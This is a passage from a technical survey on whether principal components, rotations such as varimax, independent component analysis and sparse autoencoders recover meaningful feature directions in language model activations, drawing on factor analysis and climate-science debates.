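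Rare large values can also make the error much larger than North's formula gives. The 2 in that formula is correct for Gaussian data. More generally, the error is $\lambda\sqrt{(\kappa - 1)/N}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the centred score divided by $\lambda^2$, which is 3 for a Gaussian. The direction along which activations move by 10 units on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.01 and a kurtosis of about 10,000. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the estimated variance has a typical error of 0.01, as large as the variance itself, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.00014. More than a third of such samples would contain no such token.

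### Late components

The later principal components of language model activations have similar variances. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to the covariance eigenvalues of transformer activations and reports exponents of around 1.2 to 1.3. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for activations inside the feed-forward layers. If $\lambda_j$ is proportional to $j^{-1.2}$, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by a fraction of about $1.2/j$, or 12% at the tenth component, 1.2% at the hundredth and 0.12% at the thousandth.

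A late component also has many close neighbours on both sides, and the errors from mixing with each of them add up. According to the formula for the axes, keeping the total error to about 6 degrees requires roughly 25,000 independent activations for the tenth component, 2.3 million for the hundredth and 230 million for the thousandth. Real spectra are less smooth than a power law, so some late components will have wider gaps than a power law predicts and others will have narrower gaps.

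If variance falls with component rank as a power law with exponent 1.2, the components after the hundredth together hold about 22% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space. Their axes are uncertain, but this matters little for compression because mixing them mostly exchanges directions with nearly the same variance. To interpret a single late component, such as the 700th, a researcher would first need to show that another sample of text gives the same component.

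### Units and inner products

Rescaling one coordinate turned PC1 in the four-token example, and more data would not have prevented that. At a language model's output stage, the choice of units can be entirely a matter of bookkeeping. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the model turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, and each token $y$ in its vocabulary has an *unembedding* vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

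$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top \gamma,$$

so one can transform all the context vectors, compensate in the unembedding vectors, and have a model that makes exactly the same predictions. The covariance of the context vectors changes from $C$ to $A^{-\top} C A^{-1}$. Unless $A$ is a rotation or a reflection, possibly combined with one overall change of scale, this generally changes the principal components as well.

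Suppose the context vectors have two coordinates with variances of 5 and a covariance of 3. PC1 then lies at 45 degrees, and its score is $0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2$. Now double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 6 \\ 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and PC1 lies at 19 degrees. In the old units its score is $1.89x_1 + 0.33x_2$. The two versions of PC1 would rank texts differently, although the two models behave identically. In the extreme case, $A$ whitens the context vectors, giving every direction a variance of one. All the eigenvalues are then tied and PCA has no preferred axes left.

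The residual stream is less flexible in many models because they apply RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it. Rotations preserve this size, but unequal rescaling changes it in a way that no adjustment of the weights can undo. Accordingly, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which lists the weight changes that preserve a small transformer's function, allows only rotations of the residual stream but any positive rescaling of single neurons inside the MLP. Ordinary length is therefore somewhat meaningful in the residual stream, but not fully, because each layer usually multiplies the normalised coordinates by its own learned gains, so different layers scale the same activation differently.

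In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed deriving the inner product from the model itself. Their *causal inner product* aims to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person it describes. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors with their covariance $\Sigma_\gamma$ over the vocabulary and then taking ordinary dot products. Context vectors undergo the inverse transformation, so the squared length of a context vector $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda^\top \Sigma_\gamma \lambda$. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the raw token scores $\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$ from which the model computes its probabilities.

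PCA with this notion of length finds the directions that best reconstruct those token scores, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Its component scores also stay the same under any matrix $A$, because $\Sigma_\gamma$ changes along with the context vectors. The causal inner product therefore removes the arbitrariness at the output stage, but it may not make the directions more meaningful. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found no such benefit when it whitened representations in this way before aligning them between languages, across 17 models and four language pairs. The eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance did not measurably improve the alignment compared with random directions that had the same eigenvalues.

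### Which text goes into the sample

The components also depend on the mixture of text. Suppose code shifts activations by a distance $a$ along some direction. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens are code, the shift adds a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$ along that direction. This is $0.25a^2$ in a sample that is half code and about $0.01a^2$, 25 times less, in a sample with 1% code. The direction might be PC1 in the first sample but rank much lower in the second, mixed with unrelated directions of similar variance. Sampling more tokens from each mixture would not remove this difference, because the mixtures themselves have different principal components.

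Including or excluding a single token position can have an even larger effect. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few extremely large values, mainly at the first token of each text. Excluding the first position reduces PC1's share to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, large values also occur at other positions, and PC1's share stays at 99.7% without the first position.

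A simple way to check stability is to repeat PCA on fresh samples. *Structural Inference* (2025) argues that principal components must be stable under the choice of tokens before they can be given a meaning, and recomputes them on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. Its components summarise how parts of a small model respond to changes in the data, rather than activations, but the check applies equally well to activations. It can reveal instability caused by sampling error or nearly equal eigenvalues, but detecting dependence on the data mixture requires changing the mixture.

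### Stability across training runs

PCA has the advantage of being reproducible. It involves no random choices, so two people who run it on the same activations get the same axes, except for signs and any components with exactly equal variance. The components also rotate with the activations. If a rotation $R$ changes every activation $h$ to $Rh$, the covariance matrix $C$ becomes $RCR^\top$ and its eigenvectors $v_j$ become $Rv_j$. The scores stay the same, since $(Rv_j)^\top(Rh) = v_j^\top h$, whereas individual coordinates of the residual stream generally change.

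This would be useful if separately trained models differed mainly by a rotation. McCann studied a toy transformer and nine versions of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, that differ only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others, and at most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean activation. McCann then fitted the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activations, and the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Two models whose activations differed only by such a rotation would have the same principal component scores on every text, even though their raw coordinates were unrelated.

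There are several reasons to doubt that the rotation account is exact. After the rotation, the strength of individual SAE features correlated only 0.25–0.44 on average between Pythia models. High explained variance is also weak evidence when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1. McCann also reports that the directions of SAEs from different seeds matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the rotation account, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have left almost no such match.

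Direct comparisons of coordinates also suggest that the rotation is not purely random. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another and tested the pairs on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after they randomly rotated one of the models. The advantage was small, but the original coordinates did better in all 12 model pairs.

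A rotation probably captures the leading components better than the later ones. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between models trained on different languages. The remaining error was large, but 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which the target model's activations varied most. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found closer agreement between models that differ only in their training stage. It averaged Gemma 2 27B's activations for each of several hundred roles the model was asked to play, and ran PCA on the averages. Repeating this on the same responses with the version of the model from before chat training gave nearly identical components.

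SAEs are less reproducible than PCA even on a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful decomposition of activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

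Part of this instability resembles the linear autoencoder's. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Some features reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features spanned much the same subspace each time, so the runs often differed in their axes within that subspace. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

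Although reproducibility can thus be a sign of importance, Delisle and Tan found that the GPT-2 SAE features that looked most important were rarely reproducible. They ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, and an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. Most of these features helped reconstruct PC1. The SAEs limited how many features could be active but not how strongly, so several features partly aligned with PC1 could reconstruct it as well as one fully aligned feature, because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancelled out. Each run found a different group of such features. Penalizing the strength of feature activations, which discourages this cancellation, raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 6% to 95%.

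PC1 was stable in these experiments. It accounts for 97% of the variance, far more than PC2, so any large sample that includes the first tokens will give the same axis. Although PC1 is the best-determined axis, in Llama-3.1-8B it mostly marks the start of a text. An untrained network also has distinct eigenvalues, and therefore unique principal components. In both cases, the axes are unique because PCA ranks directions by variance. Ranking directions by their effect on the model's predictions would usually also give a unique set of axes, but there is no general reason for it to be the same set.

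## The rotation problem and ways to choose a rotation

Every set of perpendicular axes for a principal subspace gives the same reconstruction, so the reconstruction error cannot show which axes are meaningful. Choosing axes in $k$ dimensions means fixing $k(k-1)/2$ angles, or 1,225 angles for 50 components. PCA chooses the axes by variance, and other criteria lead to other axes. Psychologists and statisticians have argued since the 1930s about whether any of these axes correspond to something real.

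### Simple structure and varimax

The argument began in *factor analysis*, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors. Suppose students take two verbal tests and two mathematical ones. PC1 might weight the four tests (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and PC2 might weight them (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). An analyst could call these "general ability" and "better with words than with numbers". Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which look like verbal and mathematical ability. Both pairs fit the scores equally well, but they correspond to different theories of intelligence.

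The psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred the second kind of answer and looked for rotations with *simple structure*, in which most of the weights are zero. Rohe and Zeng (2020) reprint the five conditions he set in 1947 in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Two of them are that every row of the table of weights should contain at least one zero and that, for any pair of factors, few rows should have nonzero weights on both. When the conditions hold, a scatter plot of two factors shows what Thurstone called "radial streaks", with many points near the origin and most of the others along two lines through it. Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the plots by eye. He complained that his idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

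In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced the judgement by eye with a formula. For a table of weights $b_{j\ell}$ with $p$ rows and $k$ columns, Kaiser's *varimax* method picks the rotation that maximises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_{j\ell}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_{j\ell}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

Each bracket is the variance of the squared weights in one column, which is high when a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero. In the example with four tests, all the squared weights are 0.25 before rotation, so the criterion is zero. After rotation, each column has two squared weights of 0.5 and two of 0, so the criterion is 0.125.

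The rows here are tests, so varimax finds factors that involve few tests. For a language model, it would find directions that involve few coordinates of the residual stream, which is of little use if individual coordinates have no special meaning. One can instead apply varimax to the scores, with one row for each token. It then searches for directions along which most tokens score close to zero and a few score high, as expected of a sparse feature.

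### When rotation recovers real factors

The statisticians had a good reason to protest, because if the hidden factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well, as Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956. Independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which has no preferred axes. Statistics textbooks have included this result ever since, often with the observation that rotated components tend to be easier to interpret.

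Rohe and Zeng reconcile the two with a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell from 1860. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian stays the same under every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the distribution of the data contains some information about the original axes.

Varimax can use this trace if the factors are heavy-tailed. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian, then PCA followed by varimax recovers them, up to their order and signs, as the sample grows. They also prove that any sufficiently sparse variable, meaning one that equals zero with a probability between 5/6 and 1, meets the kurtosis condition. The streaks Thurstone looked for are a sign of sparsity, so he was unknowingly checking whether the data could determine the rotation.

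Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They computed 50 principal components, discarded twelve dominated by a few unusual articles, and rotated the first eight that remained. Plots of the original components showed clear streaks at an angle to the axes. After rotation, the streaks ran along the axes, so most articles scored close to zero on most factors. So in this collection, the sparse directions lay in the principal subspace but were not the principal components. The plots alone don't show that each sparse direction is a topic.

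The theorem covers an ideal case. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sufficient sample size when the kurtosis $\kappa$ is only slightly above 3. Part of the bound grows as $1/(\kappa-3)^2$, so halving the excess over 3 can quadruple this sample size, though it is unclear whether that much data is necessary. The theorem's assumption of independence may be a bigger problem for language models. A feature for legal documents and a feature for citations of court cases would often be active on the same tokens. Varimax would still return axes, but the theorem would not guarantee that they were the features.

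### The dispute over weather patterns

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about principal components, which they call empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs). Each component is a map with a weight at every location, and the dispute is about whether such a map shows a physical process. *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science* (Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2007) credits Edward Lorenz with introducing the name in 1956.

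In the 1970s C. E. Buell argued that the maps often reflect the shape of the region under study. Suppose four weather stations stand in a line, all with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for stations two steps apart and 0.125 for the two ends. PC1 then has the same sign at every station, and PC2 has weights proportional to (2, 1, −1, −2). PC2 contrasts one half of the line with the other, although the correlations depend only on distance and the middle is not physically special. If one drops the last two stations, PC2 becomes proportional to (1, −1). The first two stations, which had the same sign in the original PC2, now have opposite signs even though the weather has not changed.

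Michael Richman made the fullest case for rotation in 1986. Hannachi, Jolliffe and colleagues (2006), in *In Search of Simple Structures in Climate*, list his four complaints about unrotated components: they depend on the shape of the region, they change when one analyses only part of it, they suffer from sampling error, and they misrepresent the physical relationships in the data. Part of the trouble is that the maps must be orthogonal, while physical processes need not be. John Horel pointed out in 1981 that if the first map has the same sign everywhere, the second generally must have both signs, with its zero line running through the places where the first is strongest. Rotation usually gives more local patterns, which many climate scientists find easier to connect with a physical process.

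Principal components can mix known causes. In *Pairwise-rotated EOFs of Global SST*, Chen, Wallace and Tung found that the components of global sea temperatures combine El Niño, which varies from year to year, with global warming and slower oscillations in the Pacific and the Atlantic. They rotated the components in pairs to separate these causes. But varimax-rotated components, like ordinary ones, can fail to recover the modes that produced the data, as Dietmar Dommenget and Mojib Latif warned in 2002 using a simple artificial example.

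Ian Jolliffe, a statistician who wrote a standard textbook on PCA, objected that the result of a rotation depends on too many arbitrary choices. Hannachi, Jolliffe and colleagues listed these in a 2006 paper: which criterion to use, whether the new axes must be perpendicular, and how many components to rotate. Computing a 21st principal component leaves the first 20 unchanged, but including it in a rotation can change all of them. In the experience of Hannachi and colleagues, the number of components often matters more than the criterion. They also mention that varimax was among the least accurate criteria in Richman's own tests, although those tests used synthetic data and may not apply more widely.

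The scaling of the axes before rotation also determines whether rotation loses uncorrelated scores or perpendicular axes. Consider again the covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. Rotating its unit-length principal axes by 45 degrees gives the original coordinate axes, which are perpendicular but have scores with a correlation of 0.6. If each principal axis is first multiplied by its standard deviation, the same rotation gives axes along (3, 1) and (1, 3), which have uncorrelated scores but are only 53 degrees apart. Rotation preserves both properties only if the eigenvalues are equal, so rotating components with nearly equal eigenvalues changes them very little.

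Some statisticians have tried to get simple patterns without a separate rotation. One method maximises variance, as PCA does, but with a constraint that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Jolliffe, Uddin and Vines (2002), in *Simplified EOFs*, tested three alternatives to rotation on Mediterranean sea temperatures and considered all three better than standard rotation. However, each simplified the main sources of variation differently, so an analyst would still have to choose between them.

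Richman's side has the stronger argument about the principal components themselves, because an axis that changes with the boundary of the map is unlikely to represent a physical process. Jolliffe's objections are strong reasons not to treat any one rotation as the correct one. Hannachi and colleagues concede that maximising variance does not guarantee a physical meaning, but they add that knowing in advance whether the result has one would require already knowing the physical modes, which would make the analysis pointless. Language model researchers can also apply the use test to a candidate axis, which is impossible with a weather record.

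### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that each observation is a mixture $x = As$ of independent hidden sources $s$, and estimates the sources from the mixtures alone. *Independent component analysis of climate data* (Hannachi, Unkel and colleagues, 2009) describes ICA as a new look at EOF rotation.

Suppose there are as many sources as dimensions, and each source has mean zero and variance one. The covariance of $x$ is then $C = AA^\top$. Whitening replaces $x$ with $z = C^{-1/2}x$, so that $z = Qs$ with $Q = C^{-1/2}A$, and

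$$QQ^\top = C^{-1/2}AA^\top C^{-1/2} = I.$$

So $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening uses all the information in the covariance but doesn't determine $Q$, because rotating $z$ leaves its covariance equal to the identity. Finding $Q$ requires some other property of the data.

ICA looks for the rotation that makes the scores as far from Gaussian as possible. It does this because sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and even a mixture of two sources is usually closer to a Gaussian than the less Gaussian of the two.

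Take two independent sources on perpendicular axes. Each is zero on 90% of tokens, $+\sqrt{10}$ on 5% and $-\sqrt{10}$ on the other 5%. Both have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 10. The covariance matrix is the identity, so the variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first source is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for every $\theta$. PCA has no preferred axes here, however many tokens one collects. The kurtosis does depend on the angle. Expanding the fourth power of $s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ and averaging gives

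$$\kappa(\theta) - 3 = (\kappa_1 - 3)\cos^4\theta + (\kappa_2 - 3)\sin^4\theta,$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the kurtoses of the two sources.

| Angle from the first source | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10.0 |
| 15° | 1 | 9.1 |
| 30° | 1 | 7.4 |
| 45° | 1 | 6.5 |

The kurtosis rises again beyond 45 degrees and returns to 10 at 90 degrees, where the second source lies. It reaches the same maximum at 180 and 270 degrees. ICA therefore finds the two sources but does not determine their order or signs. An axis at 45 degrees has a nonzero score whenever one source is active without the other, so it would fail the one-concept test even though it has as much variance as either source.

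The formula also shows why ICA works with at most one Gaussian source. If only the second source is Gaussian, its term is zero, the kurtosis is highest along the first source, and the second must lie at a right angle to it. If both are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3 in every direction and ICA can find neither. With several Gaussian sources, ICA can find the non-Gaussian ones and the subspace that the Gaussian ones span, but not the individual Gaussian sources' axes within it.

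Varimax applied to whitened scores is closely related to ICA, since it also maximises fourth powers. The two differ when a source has light tails. A property that is $+1$ on half of all tokens and $-1$ on the other half has a kurtosis of 1. For two such properties, the formula gives 1 along each source and 2 at 45 degrees. Varimax would return the two mixtures at 45 degrees because their kurtosis is larger, while an ICA method that maximises the distance from 3 in either direction would return the sources. Varimax is therefore poorly suited to a feature that splits the tokens evenly, even if that feature is perfectly independent of the others.

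Non-Gaussianity can be misleading too. If one token in a million has an extreme value along some direction and the rest are at zero, the kurtosis along that direction is about a million. An ICA method based on raw kurtosis would pick that direction even though it describes a single token. Whitening can also amplify noise, because it gives directions with very little variance the same weight as PC1. It also leaves the resulting components with no natural order.

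### ICA on language model activations

ICA has had a poor reputation in language model research, partly because standard software often fails on model activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) adapted it for three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million activations from each residual-stream layer, at random positions in varied documents. They also analysed each model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens as they enter the first layer.

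Liu and Han use FastICA, which whitens the activations and then adjusts the rotation step by step until the components stop changing. It measures non-Gaussianity with the function $\log\cosh$, which grows much more slowly than a fourth power and so gives less weight to extreme values. On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, all the components settled in only 2 of the 12 layers. Liu and Han then divided every activation by its length before fitting (row normalisation), which limits the influence of tokens with extremely large activations. This raised the number of successful layers to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer components than dimensions. A component that settles in one run may still come out differently in another run or on other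 text, which is a weakness compared with PCA.

To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, excluding those that had not settled. An expert read the highest-scoring texts for each component, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 in a sentence of tactical advice for a video game and 0.2 in a similarly built sentence about not leaving before dinner. Of the 150 components, the expert labelled 127 with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with further sentences and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6.

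The audit did not include principal components, SAE features or random directions. The 127 out of 150 result is good evidence that people can describe most ICA components, but it doesn't show that they can describe a larger share of ICA components than of principal components. Many of the labels are also simple. Of the 143 components that the summary sorts by type, 65 respond mainly to a particular word or to its spelling, such as "after" or the letter Z.

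The full list of labels is consistent with the idea that non-Gaussianity makes the axes identifiable. It gives each component's *excess kurtosis*, which is the kurtosis minus 3. Six of the 8 unclear components have an excess kurtosis below 2, compared with 1 of the 127 with high-confidence labels. The experts could see these values while labeling, which might have influenced their confidence, but the difference is large. A nearly Gaussian component may be hard to label because the data gave ICA little information for determining its direction.

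However, a component with high kurtosis is not necessarily important. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs to become active, and found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Searching for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour features of single words and short phrases over features of a whole passage.

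Liu and Han compared ICA directly with PCA on *sparse probing*, a test from the benchmark SAEBench. For each category of text, such as world news, the test ranks a method's components by how well they separate that category from the others in training texts. It then trains a linear classifier on only the top few components and measures its accuracy on new texts. The result depends on the choice of axes because the classifier uses so few components. A linear classifier given all the scores could undo any rotation, so in principle it would do equally well with any set of axes for the same space.

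ICA was more accurate than PCA in all three models, and it was competitive with publicly available SAEs, which have many more directions. The accuracies are averages over eight datasets and two layers per model (layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, and layers 12 and 20 of the other two). These layers may not be representative, especially since ICA was harder to fit in some layers than in others. Row normalisation could also explain part of the advantage unless it was also applied for PCA. Rotating the principal components at random would be a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of ICA's axes from any weakness of PCA's.

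A second SAEBench test removes the components most associated with one category and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of components, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew. Liu and Han left PCA out of this comparison. The test measures the effect on classifiers trained on the activations, so it doesn't directly show how removing components would change the text the model writes.

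The ICA components only partly matched the SAE features. Liu and Han found the SAE direction closest to each audited component, and the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each of the three models. The closest matches reached about 0.7, and in those cases the SAE feature was also active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. Some of the difference may be due to the number of directions available, because standard ICA can return at most one component per dimension.

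## Features that are not orthogonal, or outnumber the dimensions

Suppose a model builds each activation from $M$ features with unit directions $w_1, \dots, w_M$. Put the directions in the columns of a matrix $W$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features' strengths. The covariance of the activations is then

$$C = W \Sigma W^\top.$$

If every feature direction is a different principal component, the directions must be perpendicular, because principal components are. There can then be at most $d$ of them, and their strengths must be uncorrelated, because $\Sigma = W^\top C W$ is diagonal. Conversely, PCA finds features that meet these conditions, as long as no two have the same variance. The linear representation hypothesis only requires features to be directions, so it doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

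### Oblique and correlated features

Let feature A mark questions and feature B mark mentions of food. They are independent, each has a variance of 1, and their directions are 60 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.87)$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. PC1 lies halfway between the two features, and its score is $0.87(a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are their strengths. PC2 is perpendicular to PC1 and has the score $0.5(a - b)$. The components are "A plus B" and "A minus B", and neither is a feature. ICA could recover A and B here if at most one of them is Gaussian, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

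Making the features almost perpendicular does not remove the problem. At an angle $\theta$ the eigenvalues are $1 \pm \cos\theta$, so at 89 degrees they are 1.02 and 0.98, but the components are still the sum and difference of the two feature directions. Unequal variances help more. If A has four times B's variance and lies 60 degrees from it, PC1 is only 7 degrees from A, but PC2 must be perpendicular to PC1, so it is 37 degrees from B. At 85 degrees, the errors shrink to about 2 and 7 degrees. PCA can therefore approximate a few features that are nearly perpendicular and differ greatly in variance.

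Perpendicular features cause the same problem if they are correlated. Suppose A marks German text and B marks text about Berlin, and the two have perpendicular directions, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The eigenvalues are again 1.5 and 0.5, and the components are the sum and the difference. Mutually exclusive features are negatively correlated. If 10% of texts are French, 10% are German and none are both, the correlation is −0.11, and PC1 in the plane of the two features is "French minus German".

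If two features have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and the cosine between their directions is $c$, then the variance is $(1+\rho)(1+c)$ along the sum of the two directions and $(1-\rho)(1-c)$ along their difference.

| Angle | Correlation | Variance along the sum | Variance along the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
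| 60° | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The eigenvalues cannot show whether two features overlap in direction or in the texts where they occur. In the last row, the two effects cancel, so PCA has no preferred axes.

The third row may be the most relevant to language models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied superposition with correlated features, whereas earlier toy models usually had independent ones. The networks arranged features by how often they were active together, so that interference between active features was helpful. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, and it produced clusters of related meanings like those in real language models. In such a cluster, PC1 could be a sum of the features for contracts, courts and statutes. People could accurately describe that component as "law" even if the model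 had no separate feature for law.

### More features than dimensions

Now place three independent features of unit variance 120 degrees apart in a plane. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = w_1 w_1^\top + w_2 w_2^\top + w_3 w_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 1.5 in every direction, so the principal axes are arbitrary, however large the sample. Choosing the axis along $w_1$ by hand would not isolate the first feature either, because with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the score on that axis is $a - (b + c)/2$. The score on the perpendicular axis is $0.87(b - c)$. If the three strengths have the same kurtosis, the kurtosis of the scores is also the same in every direction, so varimax on the scores cannot determine the axes.

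No other rotation criterion could fully solve this, because every rotation has $d$ perpendicular axes, which give $d$ scores and can list at most $d$ features. Methods that don't use perpendicular axes are also limited. In this example, strengths of (1, 1, 1) produce the activation zero, exactly as (0, 0, 0) does, so no method can recover arbitrary strengths from the activation. Recovery requires some restriction on which strengths can occur together, and researchers usually assume that few features are active at once.

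### What a sparse dictionary can recover

Sparse dictionary learning uses this assumption. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) presents the method as a generalisation of PCA. Both methods minimise the squared error $\|X - DZ\|^2$, where $X$ holds the activations, $D$ the directions and $Z$ their strengths, but a sparse dictionary can have more than $d$ directions and lets only $m$ of them be active at a time.

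Suppose only one of the three features in the plane is active at a time, with positive strength. Every activation then lies on one of three rays. For the activation $2w_2$, the dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0, 2 and 0, which are the correct strengths. A simple SAE computes feature strengths this way, and zeroing the negative values lets it separate three features in two dimensions.

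With more active features, the answer may not be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* gives a condition for uniqueness based on the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different descriptions with at most $m$ active features each. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ were two such descriptions. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2m$ directions would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active feature but not for two. For example, if strengths can be negative, the same activation could come from $w_2$ and $w_3$ together or from $w_1$ alone, because $w_2 + w_3 = -w_1$.

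Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical (the problem is NP-hard), so researchers use other conditions. A classical one depends on the *coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two directions in the dictionary, and guarantees uniqueness if

$$m < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

When directions greatly outnumber dimensions, $\mu$ cannot be much below $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so the guarantee covers at most about 32 active features. This is a worst-case guarantee, and recovery is possible for many more active features when the directions are chosen at random. The number of dimensions needed then grows only roughly as $m \log(M/m)$.

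These conditions concern the strengths when the dictionary is already known. Learning the dictionary also requires data in which the features occur in different combinations. If two features are always active together, reconstruction alone cannot separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A small dictionary can also merge features that often occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares it to a very limited vocabulary, in which one might define a single word "sidewalktree" for two things that often appear together. Larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most prevalent, but nobody knows how many true features there are.

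SAEs may fall short of what dictionary learning can do in principle. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries they learn allow unique recovery, and their encoders may be too simple to find the right strengths even when the dictionary is correct. The example in the plane shows the problem with the encoder. If the second and third features both have a strength of 1, their dot products with the activation are only 0.5. Another reading direction would not fix this, because reading the second feature correctly alongside either of the others requires a direction perpendicular to both $w_1$ and $w_3$, and the plane has none. Traditional dictionary methods instead search for the best strengths for each activation, which Barez and colleagues consider too slow for modern language models.

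*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that most proofs that dictionary learning recovers the true features also assume that a particular process generated the data. Nobody has shown that language model activations come from such a process. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of SAE features recurred under another random seed, which suggests that these SAEs were not recovering a unique dictionary. Unlike PCA, a sparse dictionary can contain more than $d$ features, but any particular SAE may still have found the wrong ones.

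### The precedent from natural images

The best-known comparison of PCA with sparse coding used photographs of natural scenes. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field cut small square patches from the photographs and treated the pixel values of each patch as a vector. The principal components of such patches are wave patterns that extend across the whole patch, largely because the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on the distance between them.

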